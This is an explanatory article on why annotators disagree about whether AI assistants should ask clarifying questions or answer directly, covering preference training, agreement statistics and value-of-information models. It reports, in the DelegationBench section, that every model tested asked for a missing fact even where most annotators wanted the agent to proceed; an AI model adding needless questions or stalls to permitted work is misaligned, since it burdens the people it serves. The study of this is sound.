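# Clarifying questions versus direct answers: how annotators disagree about helpful assistant replies

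## What is a clarifying question, and how do annotators' choices train an assistant?

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks to find out what the user wants, before or instead of giving a full answer. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Developers train them partly on comparisons in which a person, called an annotator, reads a request and two candidate replies and picks the better one. Many requests leave out something the right answer depends on. When one reply answers such a request directly and the other asks what the user meant, annotators often disagree about which is more helpful. Their choices help determine how readily the trained assistant asks clarifying questions.

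### Four ways to reply

For *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) asked three assistants in May 2024, "Who is the highest paid football player?" Gemini answered for American football and named the NFL quarterback Joe Burrow, at $55 million a year. GPT-4 answered for soccer and named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, at around €200 million each. Claude 3 Sonnet also answered for soccer, but used figures from 2023 and put Kylian Mbappé first, at about €72 million. None of them asked which sport the user meant. The request is underspecified because it leaves open the sport and, less obviously, the year and whether pay includes endorsements.

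The table shows four kinds of reply to it. The names and sums come from the Gemini and GPT-4 answers; the wording is illustrative.

| Kind of reply | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Picks one reading and answers it | Joe Burrow, at $55 million a year. |
| Clarifying question | Asks which reading the user means | Do you mean soccer or American football? |
| Multi-interpretation answer | Answers several readings at once | In soccer, Ronaldo and Benzema, at about €200 million each; in the NFL, Burrow, at $55 million. |
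| Mixed reply | Gives a provisional answer and also asks | In the NFL it is Burrow, at $55 million. Or did you mean soccer? |

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) defines a request as underspecified when its words alone do not determine the user's goal. Taken strictly, that covers a great many requests, so the paper grades underspecification as critical if a good reply is hard to give without the missing facts, and minor if the assistant can reply well anyway. The researchers used a language model to classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it rated more than 23 percent as critical. For example, one of these requests asked for places to park near 72nd Street without naming a city.

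Researchers categorize the possible replies slightly differently. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a choice between guessing, listing several interpretations and asking, and say that no option is always best. For example, a list is inconvenient on a small screen or over a car's loudspeaker, while some desktop users would rather skim a long answer than go back and forth. Herlihy and colleagues also distinguish an assistant that asks up to three questions from one that "interrogates" the user with more.

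Some papers call a multi-interpretation answer an Overton response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a public regards as acceptable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) applied the name to replies that cover every reasonable answer to a query. That is a little broader than a multi-interpretation answer, since a question can have several reasonable answers even when everybody reads it the same way.

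Direct answers also differ in whether they acknowledge ambiguity. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that research a topic and write up the result, distinguishes an agent that states its assumption and proceeds from one that shows no sign of having noticed the ambiguity. Both give a direct answer in the sense used here, but a soccer fan who reads "Assuming you mean the NFL" can at least see what went wrong.

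Mixed replies, which answer and then ask a question, fit badly into most of these schemes. The classifier in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* assigns each reply to exactly one class, and it counts a reply as asking only if the question comes before a full answer or replaces it. In *Diverging Preferences*, a study of why annotators disagree, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort replies into single answers, Overton responses, requests for clarification and a remainder. Their prompt lists requests for clarification under the heading "Refusal". Neither scheme has an obvious category for mixed replies, so published counts of clarifying questions may miss them.

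### Clarifying questions and follow-up questions

Clarifying questions differ from follow-up questions, which build on a request the assistant has already understood and seek further detail or keep the conversation going. If Gemini had named Burrow and added "Would you like to know how the contract breaks down?", that would have been a follow-up question.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people and assistants reach mutual understanding in logged conversations, distinguishes clarifying from following up. Someone who clarifies is still unsure what the other party meant, while someone who follows up implies that they have understood. In the paper's example of a clarification, a user wants a story and the assistant asks whether the user also wants a plan for writing one.

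The distinction between clarifying and follow-up questions is easier to state than to apply. Whether "Do you want salary only, or endorsements too?" is a clarifying question or a follow-up depends on whether the reader finds "paid" ambiguous. Three of the researchers labelled ten conversations from each of three datasets by hand, using a longer list of conversational moves that also included corrections and acknowledgments. Much of their early disagreement was over clarifying versus follow-up questions. After a round of discussion and relabelling, they reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71 for the whole list, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because they had discussed the hard cases, two people working separately from the same written definitions would probably agree less.

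### From a preference pair to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Later developers have changed parts of the training sequence, but it is still the usual starting point.

Training an assistant on preferences begins with annotators comparing replies. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine replies to the same request from best to worst. Ranking four replies yields six preference pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and ranking nine yields 36. Other projects show annotators two replies and ask how much better one is, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly discard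 the strength of the preference before training and keep only which reply won.

Next, developers merge the labels. When several annotators have judged the same pair, the standard practice is to take a majority vote, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues, however, had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money, so their data don't record whether other annotators would have disagreed about those pairs.

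The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a request and a reply and puts out a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(rA − rB), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two replies. Suppose the reward model gives the direct answer about football a 2 and the clarifying question a 1. The difference is 1, and logistic(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer the direct answer about 73 percent of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. Developers fit the model by adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made.

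Merging the annotators' labels affects what this fit can learn. Suppose four annotators judge the football pair and three prefer the direct answer. If the developers train on all four labels, the best fit for that pair is a reward difference of about 1.1, which the formula converts to a 75 percent chance that an annotator prefers the direct answer. If they take the majority vote first, the training data records only that the direct answer won, not that one of the four annotators preferred the question. The fit then keeps improving as the direct answer's reward rises further above the question's.

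A second kind of compression is what *Lecture 8*, a set of slides on the website of Lambert's book, describes as many features in one scalar preference. The same number combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with however the annotator felt about being asked a clarifying question.

Finally, the developers train the assistant with reinforcement learning. The assistant writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting behaviour, and a number called β sets the penalty's strength. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out the known solution to this trade-off between reward and drift. The ideal assistant's probability of giving a reply is the starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities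 of all replies add up to one.

Under that formula, a fairly mild preference among annotators can in principle become something close to a fixed habit in the assistant. Suppose an assistant can give only the two football replies above and starts out giving each half the time. With rewards of 2 and 1 and a β of 1, it ends up answering directly 73 percent of the time, which matches how often annotators prefer the direct answer. That rises to 88 percent with a β of 0.5, and to above 99.99 percent with a β of 0.1, the value Zhang, Knox and Choi use in their experiments. Real training may not reach this ideal solution, and real assistants have more than two replies to choose from.

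Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It rewrites the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of the probabilities the assistant assigns to replies, and training makes each preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent annotators give the same label. The raw percentage can flatter them, because two people who both nearly always choose direct answers will agree most of the time even if neither pays any attention to the particular pair. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

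kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each judge 100 pairs of a direct answer and a clarifying question. Each picks the direct answer 80 times, and they agree on 74 pairs. If they had chosen independently at those rates, they would both have picked the direct answer on 64 percent of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both the question on 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. If each had picked the direct answer only half the time, chance agreement would have been 50 percent, and the same 74 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.48.

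Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which loses information on a five-point scale, where "tie" against "A slightly better" is a minor disagreement and "A much better" against "B much better" is a major one. Quadratic weighting counts each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels, so a gap of one step counts 1 and a gap of four steps counts 16. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa for their preference data. Their values don't compare directly with the 0.71 that Shaikh and colleagues reached for conversational moves such as clarifying, correcting and acknowledging, because those labels have no order.

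### What the annotator cannot see

Much of the trouble over clarifying questions arises because the annotator usually did not write the request, judges only the assistant's next turn, and never learns what would have followed a clarifying question.

An annotator who follows the NFL may not think of soccer when comparing the reply that names Burrow with the reply that asks "Do you mean soccer or American football?" In that case, the question looks like a delay. A soccer fan comparing the same replies may find Burrow plainly wrong and the question sensible. The annotators did not type the request, so they don't have the user's knowledge of which sport was meant.

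Customers wrote about four in five of the requests OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model, and contractors wrote the rest. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that contractors could misread what a user intended. They told contractors to do their best to infer the intent, and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. Skipping those inputs probably removed some of the requests for which a clarifying question was most likely to be the right reply.

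The written guidance for their final evaluations did list asking for clarification as helpful behaviour when an instruction was "too confusing". In the same list, one example of sensitivity to users in other countries was that the word "football" "shouldn't mean American football". A contractor who followed that line had no ambiguity to ask about and would have marked down an answer that named Burrow.

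The limit to a single turn matters as much as the missing intent. Zhang, Knox and Choi describe a standard practice in which annotators read the conversation so far and rank candidates for the assistant's next turn, which makes it hard for them to judge what a clarifying question is worth. They can check a direct answer, but a question's value lies mostly in the later answer it makes possible, which does not yet exist when they choose. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning had the same limit. Each episode ended once the reward model had scored one reply, so a better answer two turns later could not add to the question's reward. Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that annotators in this position may find even a wrong or long-winded attempted answer more helpful than a question.

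Sometimes the person who wrote the request also compares the replies. Lambert shows an early interface from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which the annotator holds the conversation and so knows what the request meant. ChatGPT has also shown ordinary users two replies and let them pick one. Other labels come from AI judges, which are language models that compare replies in place of people, but the proportion of human to AI labels used to train the latest assistants is not public. An AI judge that reads only the request and the two replies has no more information about the user's intent than a hired annotator does.

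Even an annotator who wrote the request usually chooses a reply before the clarifying question is answered. Lambert notes that when annotators give a preference at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the reply they chose. If they pass over the clarifying question, they never see the answer it would have led to.

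## How often do annotators disagree, and how much of it is about asking or answering?

Annotators often disagree. In two public preference datasets, they preferred opposite replies in 39 and 24 percent of the pairs, with at least one annotator expressing a strong preference. Underspecified requests contributed to about a fifth of those disagreements. No published study appears to have counted how many were about whether to ask or answer.

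### Disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Developers usually publish one merged label for each preference pair, so outsiders can't see who disagreed. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels behind two existing datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose requests come mainly from real conversations with chatbots. They also restored the most disputed pairs, which the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

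MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of replies to 5,323 requests, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from the strength of preferences. Four annotators compared each pair, picked a reply or declared a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, annotators instead scored each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between their scores for the two replies, treating a difference of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant.

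A pair of replies counted as diverging when annotators preferred opposite replies and at least one of those preferences was significant. Suppose four people compare the reply that names Joe Burrow with the reply that asks "Do you mean soccer or American football?" If two slightly prefer the answer and two slightly prefer the question, the pair doesn't count as diverging, but it would if one of the four significantly preferred the question.

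| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Method | Compare the two replies | Score each reply from 1 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Much of the gap between the two projects could come from how they collected their labels, so it may not mean that MultiPref's annotators were more divided.

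The share of pairs on which annotators split depends partly on how many annotators there are. Suppose each annotator has a 20 percent chance of siding with the less popular reply. Three annotators would then split on 48 percent of pairs, and four would split on 59 percent, with no change in their preferences. Kappa compares annotators two at a time, so it doesn't have this problem.

Scoring replies one by one also hides some preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare HelpSteer2's replies directly, with no option to call a tie. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. Someone who gives both football replies a 4 may well have a favourite that the scores don't record. But scoring one reply 3 and the other 5 counts as a "significant" preference in HelpSteer2,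 even if the annotator never said that one was much better. These two effects may explain why HelpSteer2 has fewer diverging pairs overall but more with significant preferences on both sides.

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also differed in their annotators and requests. MultiPref had 189 annotators, recruited through the research platform Prolific, while HelpSteer2 had about 1,000, all based in the United States and recruited through the data company Scale AI. MultiPref included requests designed to draw out harmful replies, so its annotators could also disagree about refusals.

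### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. The table gives the share of diverging pairs in which each cause contributed to the disagreement.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid reading of the request to follow | 20% | 22% |
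| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is nicer | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining because the assistant can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
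| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, made-up facts and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply is 356 words long and the other is 53, and sensible people could choose either.

The columns add up to 161 and 162 percent because a pair can have several causes, about 1.6 on average. A figure of 20 percent for underspecification therefore means it was one of the causes in a fifth of diverging pairs. Some of the annotators who disagreed on those pairs may have cared more about length or formatting.

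Identifying the causes took judgment. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Kappa here counts two people as agreeing only if they list exactly the same causes. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but can count overlapping lists as partial agreement, was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples were also small. If the percentages come from the 50 new pairs, a share of 20 percent is ten pairs, and given sampling error alone, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percent.

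Still, the figures allow a rough estimate. Underspecification contributed to a diverging preference on about 8 percent of all pairs in MultiPref (a fifth of the 39 percent with diverging preferences). The same calculation for HelpSteer2 gives about 5 percent.

Requests with more than one good answer are much more common than that. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three annotators classify 150 pairs of replies drawn from six datasets, and by majority vote 106 of the requests allowed several correct answers. Many such requests, like one for a poem about autumn, are clear even though they can be answered in many ways. The same annotators judged that the two replies were paraphrases in 26 of the pairs, so disagreement over which is better may mean very little there.

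### Where asking versus answering fits

None of the ten categories is specifically for cases where one reply asks a clarifying question and the other answers directly. The closest is task underspecification, which Zhang and colleagues define as disagreement between replies that address different valid interpretations of the request. Taken literally, that definition describes two replies that both answer directly.

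Their example is a HelpSteer2 request that reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program that people operate by typing commands. In one reply, the assistant acts the part by introducing itself as a robust, scalable PostgreSQL server. In the other, it agrees to pretend, prints the program's command prompt and adds "Now what?" A user who wanted to practise database commands could start typing after the second reply but would have little use for the first.

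The assistant that replies "Now what?" has already decided that the user wants a simulated terminal and is waiting for a command, so it isn't asking a clarifying question in the sense used here. A clarifying question would have been something like "Do you want me to respond to database commands, or describe myself as a server?"

The football request shows the same gap in the taxonomy. A reply that names Burrow and a reply that names Cristiano Ronaldo follow different readings, so a disagreement between them fits the definition of underspecification well. If the second reply instead asks which sport the user meant, it follows neither reading. A researcher might still choose underspecification as the cause, but might choose verbosity if the annotator disliked the question for containing no information, or refusal if the annotator saw it as a failure to do the task. The paper lists a similar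 borderline case under capabilities. A user types a garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", and one reply says it is impossible to evaluate while the other offers a possible interpretation.

Disagreements about asking could therefore be more or less common than the 8 and 5 percent estimated above. The researchers also used a reward model to pick the 50 requests it predicted would be most divisive in WildBench, a test built from real user requests. Among these, they found six underspecified requests to which at least one assistant had replied by asking for clarification. Because the requests were chosen by prediction, this count doesn't show how often annotators actually disagree about clarifying questions.

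Two studies from October 2026 come closer to measuring this disagreement. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people a set of requests, each with three possible replies: a direct answer, a question to clarify the task or keep the conversation going, and a question meant to make the user think further. Between 73.5 and 77.4 percent of judgments matched the most common choice for the item, depending on whether participants were choosing the reply they preferred, the one that felt natural or the one that made them curious.

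The share of judgments that match each item's most common choice makes agreement look high when few people judge each item. The study had 230 judgments of 93 items, or about 2.5 per item. If two people choose the direct answer and one chooses a question, 67 percent of the judgments match the most common choice, but only one of the three possible pairs of people (33 percent) agrees.

The study also recorded whether people found the thought-provoking question useful. At least two-thirds of the judges (and at least two people) found it useful on 18 items and not useful on 39. The other 36 items had no such consensus, though some may have had too few judges. Most of the thought-provoking questions were not clarifying questions, however. Even the reply that could contain one might instead ask a follow-up question such as "Would you like me to continue?"

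In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked about actions instead of replies. Three computer science students read 156 scenarios in which an AI agent was about to do something such as delete a file or move a meeting. They decided whether the agent should act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and gave three different answers on the remaining seven. They agreed more about whether the agent should act at all (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.543) than about which of the four options it should choose (0.437).

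Twelve of the scenarios deliberately left out a necessary fact. Most annotators wanted the agent to ask for it in eight of these and to go ahead without it in three, and the remaining one had no majority. All ten AI models in the study asked for the fact every time. So some people prefer that the assistant proceed even in cases designed to call for a question. But three annotators and 12 cases are too few to estimate a rate for ordinary chatbot requests, which also differ in that a wrong guess rarely deletes anything.

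### Real differences or inconsistent choices?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. They find that more than 75 percent involve factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified request. They base their conclusion on reading pairs of replies and seeing a sensible reason to prefer either one. This is good evidence that reasonable people could differ over a pair, but weaker evidence that these annotators actually held different views, since a tired annotator who chooses at random may also pick a defensible reply.

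A more direct test is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use remembered information about a user, ten participants judged pairs of replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called a reply much better, and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better.

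If people repeat their own choices only 68 percent of the time, two people with identical tastes would agree only about that often. The sample is tiny and the subject is different, but the result suggests that not every split between annotators reflects a difference in views. It also supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to ignore pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators have no real opinion until someone asks for one, and then make one up from whatever cues are available. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgment about harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. These were ratings of harm, though, and people may be less sure about harm than about whether a reply is helpful.

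The theoretical paper *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that identifying persistent disagreement requires repeated judgments from the same annotators. A single round of anonymous choices can look the same whether half the annotators always want a clarifying question or all of them are undecided. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per pair, but that isn't the same as repeated judgments from one annotator.

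### How one divisive kind of pair lowers agreement

Even without a count, some arithmetic shows how much disagreement about questions could matter. If a share p of annotators prefers one reply and everyone else prefers the other, two annotators picked at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If annotators split evenly between two replies, two annotators chosen at random will agree 50 percent of the time. Agreement rises to only 58 percent with a 70–30 split, and to about 75 percent with an 85–15 split.

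Now suppose that 15 percent of the pairs in a dataset set a clarifying question against a direct answer, and that annotators split evenly on them. On all other pairs, two annotators agree 75 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any dataset. Overall agreement is

0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 75% = 71.25%

If chance agreement is 50 percent, kappa falls from 0.50 without the divisive pairs to about 0.43 with them.

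The 15 percent may be too high. If it were 8 percent, the estimate for MultiPref pairs that diverged partly because of underspecification, overall agreement would be 73 percent and kappa 0.46. On the pairs that compare a question with an answer, annotators in this example agree no more often than they would by chance (a kappa of zero), but a developer might attribute the drop in overall agreement to a careless batch of annotators.

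The overall agreement rate of 71.25 percent doesn't show how much of the disagreement is about asking or answering. The rate would be the same if annotators split about 83–17 on every pair, whether or not a reply asked a clarifying question. To find out, a developer would have to mark which replies ask clarifying questions and calculate agreement for those pairs separately.

### Agreement in other preference datasets

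Several recent projects report agreement levels close to the made-up total above. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which studies how to calibrate AI judges, agreement among human picks was 72.1 percent. The resemblance is a coincidence and doesn't show how many of those disagreements involved questions.

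Agreement can be much higher or lower. It approached 80 percent on a sample of 300 prompts in *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically and checks it against people. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, three annotators averaged 57.6 percent agreement, and one pair agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

| Source | What annotators judged | Agreement between two annotators | Kappa |
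|---|---|---|---|
| *AttuneBench* | Replies in emotional conversations | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports | 71.4% | 0.428 |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | Picks between two candidates | 72.1% | 0.421 |
| *TaP* | Replies to 300 prompts | Almost 80% | Not given |

Subject matter accounts for some of the variation in agreement. Among the research reports, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.371 for daily life, and 0.348 for the arts.

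These kappas aren't directly comparable with the 0.268 and 0.389 for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which are quadratic-weighted. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one answer is very common. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when assistants should use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 199 of 200 pairs but got a kappa of 0, because one had accepted all 200 and the other 199, and chance would predict the same level of agreement.

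Nvidia's datasets appear to have far higher agreement than any of these. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, but they calculated the figure after removing the labels that disagreed most.

In the earlier Nvidia papers, filtering the annotations raised measured agreement considerably. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the raw labels had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average preference rounded to zero brought it to 0.878. For the original helpfulness scores, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that excluding about half of all annotations raised kappa from 0.465 to 0.791.

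Some of that second rise came from better instructions. During the project, the researchers and Scale AI clarified how annotators should judge helpfulness when a request is unclear, along with several other edge cases. They also tightened quality checks at the same time, so it isn't possible to tell how much the guidance on unclear requests contributed.

This kind of filtering could remove almost all disagreement about clarifying questions. Suppose five annotators compare a direct answer with a clarifying question, and three prefer the answer while two prefer the question. The three most similar labels all favour the answer, so the cleaned dataset shows unanimous agreement. If four annotators split two against two, any three labels include at least one from each side, so the gap between them is too wide and the filter removes the pair.

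## Why do reasonable people disagree about whether to ask or answer?

A clarifying question is worth asking if it causes the user less trouble than the mistakes it prevents would. Careful people can disagree about how much trouble the question causes or how much it prevents, as a small model shows.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a direct answer is right with probability p, and a wrong one costs the user r to correct. A clarifying question costs the user c, for the time and bother of reading and answering it, and always settles what the user meant. Answering directly then costs (1 − p)r on average, while asking costs c every time. Asking is better when

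c < (1 − p)r

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the user who requested the highest-paid football player meant the NFL. The reply that names Joe Burrow then has a p of 0.7. If the right answer is worth 1 to the user and a mistake uses up half of that, r is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A person with a c of 0.1 wants the assistant to ask, and a person with a c of 0.2 wants it to answer. They agree about what the user probably meant and how bad a mistake would be, and differ only in how much they mind a question.

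Annotators, who usually didn't write the request, have to estimate all three numbers on someone else's behalf.

### Where the idea comes from

The model is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information: how much a decision is likely to improve if the decider learns something first. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when AI agents should ask, traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

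In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied similar reasoning to office software. "Mixed initiative" means that either the user or the program can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could open the calendar, ask first, or do nothing. Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if not, and the program weights them by probability:

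expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

The formula for asking has the same form. A needless question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted calendar window, but when the user does want the calendar, asking first is worse than opening it. The program should therefore do nothing when p, the probability that the user wants the calendar, is low, open the calendar when p is high, and ask when p is in between.

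The football request has a similar middle band if the assistant can answer for whichever sport is more likely. With r still at 0.5, the person with a c of 0.1 wants a question whenever the chance that the user meant the NFL is between 20 and 80 percent. For the person with a c of 0.2, the band is only 40 to 60 percent. Anyone with a c above 0.25 never wants the question. Horvitz's LookOut let users enter their own values.

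Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, turned to which question to ask. They used posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where people often ask for missing details before they help. In their example, someone wants help with a setting on Ubuntu, a computer operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking for the make of the wifi card is a bad one because the answer wouldn't help. Asking whether the user runs one exact version on one exact type of machine is also bad, since a "no" would reveal little. They score a question q by the expected value of perfect information:

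EVPI(q) = Σ P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

For each possible answer to a question, Rao and Daumé's formula multiplies the probability of getting that answer by how useful the post would be with the answer added, then sums the results. The formula has no term for the drawbacks of asking because they wanted only to rank questions against each other.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) decide whether to ask at all by taking the average value of acting after a question, then subtracting the value of acting immediately and a penalty for asking. In the football example, acting immediately is worth 0.85 on average and acting after a question is worth 1, so the information is worth 0.15, the threshold found above.

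### Four reasons to choose differently

The table changes one number at a time and shows which reply each of the two people would prefer.

| Case | Threshold | Person with c = 0.1 | Person with c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (p = 0.7, r = 0.5) | 0.15 | Question | Answer |
| Surer that the user meant the NFL (p = 0.9) | 0.05 | Answer | Answer |
| A mistake costs more (r = 2) | 0.6 | Question | Question |
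| The question settles the matter only half the time | 0.075 | Answer | Answer |

**Guesses at what the user meant.** An annotator who follows the NFL might put p at 0.9 for the reply that names Burrow, and would then prefer that reply even with a c of 0.1. An annotator in a country where "football" means soccer might put p at 0.2. At a p of 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.4, and both people in the table would prefer the clarifying question.

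**The burden of an extra turn** varies with the situation as well as the person. Horvitz notes that a rushed user loses more when the program fails to act. The question's length matters too. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a message no penalty up to a set number of words, then a penalty that rises steadily to 1 at twice that length. On that scale, "Soccer or NFL?" would carry no penalty, while a paragraph about leagues, bonuses and endorsements could be worse than a wrong guess.

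When the stakes are high, even a small chance of error can justify a question. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, for example, a correct medical diagnosis is worth ten times as much as a correct guess in a game about animals.

How much a wrong guess matters also depends on how easily the user can correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated conversations about ambiguous questions. In some, the assistant's first answer was final, and in others the user could correct it. When corrections were possible, the assistant using their method asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. The users were language models, so the result doesn't show what people prefer. But it suggests one reason annotators may disagree, since one may imagine a user who types "no, I meant soccer" and moves on, while another imagines a user who never notices the mistake.

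The basic model assumes that a clarifying question always settles the matter. If it does so only with probability q, and the assistant otherwise guesses as before, asking is better when c < q(1 − p)r. With q at 0.5, the threshold for c drops from 0.15 to 0.075.

Annotators who both want a clarifying question may still disagree about which question is good. Rao and Daumé had ten experts judge candidate questions for 500 posts, with two experts and ten questions per post. Each expert picked the best question and marked any others they considered valid. Agreement (kappa) was 0.58 on which questions were valid but only 0.15 on which was best, though one expert's best question was usually at least valid to the other (kappa 0.87). An annotator who rejects a clarifying question may therefore be rejecting that particular question rather than the decision to ask, and a label that records only the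 winning reply doesn't distinguish the two.

### Being heard and being stalled

In the model, a question is a burden justified only by the information it yields, but people welcome some questions for other reasons. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares human supporters in emotional-support conversations with a language model playing the same role. In one conversation, a person describes being cheated on and ending the relationship. The human supporter restates this and asks, "is this right?" The supporter probably had little doubt, but the question shows that they were listening.

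The researchers examined 160 places where the human had clarified, followed up or acknowledged and the language model had not. Going by their percentages, the human asked a question to check understanding in about 12 of these and to resolve an ambiguity in about 10. If a person likes being asked, c can be negative, and the formula then favours asking even when the assistant is certain of the answer.

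A question can also feel like stalling, because the user wanted something done and now has to do more work first. One annotator may see a question as attentive while another sees it as evasive, and their estimates of p and r wouldn't explain the difference.

Clarifying questions may also change how people read the reply that follows. In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants reported 30 percent of the errors in faulty replies when the assistant had asked clarifying questions first, and 38 percent when it hadn't. People may trust an answer more after helping to specify it. If so, asking has a drawback that the model leaves out.

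### Common ground and shared effort

People had to decide when to ask each other clarifying questions long before AI assistants existed. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes conversation as joint work on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that participants share and know they share. In the paper, "grounding" means establishing that one person has understood another. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?" and answers no only after Alan says "yeah".

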